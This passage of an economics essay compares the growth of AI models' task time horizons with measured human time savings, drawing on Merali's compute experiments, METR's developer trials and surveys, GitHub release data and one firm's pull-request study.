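Merali also reports that AI raised base pay per minute by 81%, but the average time per task fell by only 6%, from 26.7 to 25 minutes, which is too little to distinguish from chance. The 81% comes from an adjusted regression with a lower starting figure. In the raw averages, pay rose by 50%, from $0.98 to $1.47 a minute. Because each task paid a fixed $15, a few very fast workers can raise average pay per minute a lot without reducing the average time much. Someone who finishes in three minutes earns $5 a minute, ten times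 as much as someone who takes half an hour.

Merali's forecast that AI could raise US productivity by about 20% over the next decade depends on which figure it starts from. It takes the 81% gain, increases it for five years as task times fall by 8% a year, and multiplies the result by the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9%) and labour's share of costs (57%). Starting from the 50% figure instead gives about 14%, and starting from the 6% fall in average time gives about 7%.

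On tasks that required no other software, Merali also had the graders mark answers that the models had written alone. The models' grades rose by half a point out of seven with each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged above 6. People averaged 3.5 working alone and about 4.3 working with a model, whether the model was weak or strong. They therefore improved the weak models' drafts and made the best models' drafts worse. Merali doesn't know why, and the translators had shown no such ceiling.

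Participants could use the models only through a text chat, so the results probably understate what current agents can do. Merali's registration of the experiment lists sixteen models and two further professions, solicitors and software engineers, so the published results cover only part of the plan.

### Comparing the savings with the time horizon

These results can be put on the same scale as the time horizon by treating working speed as a power law in compute, C. A 9% cut in time for ten times the compute means speed grows as C^0.04. The intervals below follow from Merali's standard errors.

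| | Effect of 10× the compute | Elasticity to compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, on Llama and Qwen | 2.8 times as long | 0.454 | |
| Speed of translation | 9% less time | 0.04 | 0.01 to 0.07 |
| Speed of consulting, analysis and management | 6% less time | 0.03 | −0.02 to 0.08 |

The 4.6-fold increase in compute that doubles the horizon would shorten these tasks by only 4% to 6%. Even at the top of the intervals, the elasticity of speed is about a sixth of the horizon's. The comparison is rough. The horizon estimate comes from models of different sizes within the same family, while Merali compared models from different companies and years, so differences in training methods make the effect of compute harder to isolate.

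Neither experiment can show whether the gains accelerate. If every tenfold increase in compute saves the same percentage of time, speed rises at a very slightly increasing rate with log compute, but with steeply diminishing returns to compute itself. The translation models span little more than two tenfold increases, too few to tell whether each one saves a constant percentage of time or a constant number of seconds. A saving of 8% a year would halve the time per task in a little over eight years, whereas METR's horizon doubles about every seven months.

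Part of the gap arises because Merali's tasks were short and fixed. A longer time horizon lets models do new tasks, but it saves little extra time on a ten-minute task they could already do. Once a model nearly always succeeds at a task, only faster instruction and checking can save more time.

Yet people in the second experiment were probably far from that limit. On the tasks where the best models averaged above 6, workers could have copied the answer, finished within minutes and probably collected the bonus, which required a grade of 5. Instead, AI users averaged 25 minutes per task across all the models. Reworking the answer may have been sensible, since they couldn't know that it would get a higher grade than their own. But much of the time they could have saved depended on knowing when to trust the model, and people don't automatically learn that when they get a stronger model.

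### METR's trials with software developers

METR tested AI on longer and less tidy work. Its first trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), ran from February to June 2025, when the leading models had time horizons of roughly an hour. Sixteen experienced developers chose real tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI. Their own estimates of its effect on their time were too favorable to AI by 40 percentage points on average.

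In August 2025, METR began a second trial, using newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. It published the results in February 2026 (METR 2026).

| Developers | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

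If the first two estimates are right, the time needed with AI, relative to working without it, fell by 31% between the trials. Over roughly the same period, the longest time horizon grew about four- or fivefold. However, the two intervals overlap, so the true change could be very small. (A review of coding studies, *Vibe Coding* (2026), describes the estimate for the original developers as essentially unchanged, which doesn't match METR's figures.)

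METR considers the second trial very weak evidence because the developers who expected the most from AI were often missing from it. More developers than in the first trial refused to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. The drop in pay from $150 an hour in the first trial probably contributed to this. Between 30% and 50% of participants also didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty.

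Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on seven tasks in ten and 50% on the other three. If all the tasks take equally long without AI, the average saving is 18.5%. But if a developer keeps the three tasks with the large saving out of the study, METR will measure a saving of only 5%, however carefully it randomises the rest. This problem gets worse as AI improves, because people become less willing to risk working without it.

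The first trial had this bias too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back important or daunting tasks, as well as large open-ended projects where AI might have saved more time. That makes the 19% slowdown a less reliable estimate for all of a developer's work, but it doesn't explain why the submitted tasks took longer with AI.

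An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to estimate how much the missing work might matter. Assumptions that deliberately favoured AI raised the second trial's estimated overall speed-up from 6% to 20%. The paper presents the 20% figure as a way to explore the selection problem, not as a best guess.

Timing the work has also become harder, because some developers do something unrelated while an agent runs and can't easily say how long a task took them. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when METR assigned them to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR thinks its estimates probably understate the speed-up. It is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or trials in which each person works either always with AI or always without it.

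### Estimates from workers and from AI models

If developers won't work without AI, researchers have to estimate how long the work would have taken without it. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast at their tasks but increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording of the question. One would expect this gap if people spend some of the time they save on less valuable work.

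On one of the value questions, respondents estimated their gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. These estimates rise 54% in the first year and 25% in the second, so respondents expect their gains to keep growing, but more slowly. By comparison, horizons that double every seven months more than triple each year.

METR suspects that even the value estimates are too high. About 2% of the people it emailed responded. METR's staff, who know about the errors in earlier self-reports, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could view public results from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change.

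AI models can estimate time savings much more cheaply. For METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a language model read 5,305 records of coding sessions by seven METR staff in January 2026 and judged how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. METR then compared these estimates with the time people actually spent. The savings factor ranged from about 1.5 to 13, which METR treats as a loose upper bound on the true productivity gain. Epoch AI used the same approach on work done with OpenAI's Codex and also calls the implied saving an upper bound, because engineers without AI would have built less or something different.

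Such estimates can't test how well capability turns into saved time, because the apparent saving grows automatically as agents take on longer tasks.

Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. From this, Thomas Kwa of METR concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa (2026) accounts for coding being only part of research, but he assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. Other METR staff disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

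### From more code to finished software

Evidence from outside Anthropic gives reason to doubt that assumption. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

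| Measure of output | With all three generations of AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3× |

A seventeenfold increase in lines of code led to only 30% more releases. Each doubling of commits came with only about 19% more releases. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, and agents working alongside the developer raised them by 20%. Combined, those two effects amount to a 32% increase, which is enough to account for the overall 30%, so agents working alone seem to have added commits but few releases, if any.

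Demirer, Musolff and Yang attribute the pattern to weak links, the stages where people still review and assemble the work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows, so more code does little to make up for a shortage of human effort.

They also found more new apps on three of the four marketplaces they studied, but found no increase on any of them in the use of new apps during the apps' first three months. The new apps may be poor, or people may take time to find them. Either way, developers can save time on each app without users getting much more out of it. The study can't measure quality directly, and it leaves out most software that companies build for their own use.

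One company had more success, at least by its own measure. In June 2025, the head of technology at a mid-sized software firm told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they adopted AI, and used colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to account for other trends at the company.

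The company reached its target in the tenth month. A developer's output rose about 12% when they started using AI, kept growing with use, and doubled after about nine months. Stricter controls for changes that affected everyone in the same month reduced the estimated gain to 1.5-fold. Working longer explains at most a fifth of the increase, and the additional pull requests were larger than before, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into more pull requests. The gain was concentrated in newer projects and was very small in old ones.

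Some of the work moved to code reviewers, who each handled about twice as many pull requests as before. If reviewing had taken a fifth of the week and each review still took as long, reviewing would now take two-fifths, using up much of the time saved on writing code. Instead, automated tools soon reviewed more of the code than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Developers later reversed or repaired merged changes at about the same rate as before, so lighter checking had not caused an obvious rise in errors.

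He and colleagues studied an unusually favourable case, since the company sold products with AI features and gave its developers unlimited use of AI tools. They treat the results as closer to an upper bound than an average. The company had also made merged pull requests its official target, which gave developers a reason to produce more of them regardless of their value.

Review has become lighter at other organisations too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) covers projects from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on changes made with AI as they had on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. People reviewed about 80% of changes without traceable AI use, and the share was typically eight percentage points lower for changes with it.

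The effect on quality is less clear. According to *Vibe Coding*, data from the software firm Faros AI on 22,000 developers show review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all growing several times faster than individual output. That conflicts with the flat repair rate He and colleagues found. Faros sells tools for measuring engineering work, but its panel is far larger than theirs, and the one well-run company they studied may have avoided problems that are common elsewhere.

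### Whether the savings are small or only late

Reported effects across the economy are still small. In surveys presented by Bloom (2026), executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia said that AI had had little impact on productivity over the previous three years, although firms had adopted it quickly. One explanation is that greater capability saves little human time. Another is that the savings will be large but take years to appear, because organisations adapt slowly and most studies tested models that are now old.

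The best evidence for a delay comes from He and colleagues. Developers gained little when they first got the tools and much more after months of use, and they gained most in newer projects. This resembles the spread of computers from the 1970s to the 1990s, when investment paid off only for firms that also reorganised their work. METR's returning developers may also have gone from losing time to saving it within a year. But the models improved while people were practising, so neither study can separate the effect of experience from that of better models. He and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of three successive model generations, partly because the company's records don't show which model each developer used.

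Merali's results are harder to explain by a delay in people adapting to better models. Participants were randomly assigned a model and had the same brief practice, so those with strong models were no slower to adapt than those with weak ones. Yet the strong models saved only slightly more time. Better models therefore don't save much more time on short tasks when people use them in the usual way. The experiments didn't test what happens when people redesign their work around a model or give it tasks that take days.

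The GitHub results fit both explanations. Coding activity rose with each generation of tools and tracked the launches of major models, so capability matters at that stage. The gain shrank at every later stage that depended on people. Better coding models will add little if those stages stay as they are. If companies speed up those stages, more of the code that developers already produce quickly could become finished software.

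On balance, a delay explains part of the shortfall, but it is no reason to expect time saved to catch up with the horizon. The two measure different things, and checking and other human work would limit the savings even for people who had fully adapted. The age of the models is a stronger objection to the existing trials than to the field data, which run into 2026 and still show that much of the gain in code output is lost before release.

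Merali is preparing two projects that could give better evidence. One will repeat the compute experiment on research tasks that last several days, where a longer horizon should matter more. The other, ECONbench, will have a standing panel of professionals do standard tasks whenever a company releases a major model. If some of the panel kept using an older model as they gained experience, comparing them with the rest would separate the effect of practice from the effect of better AI.
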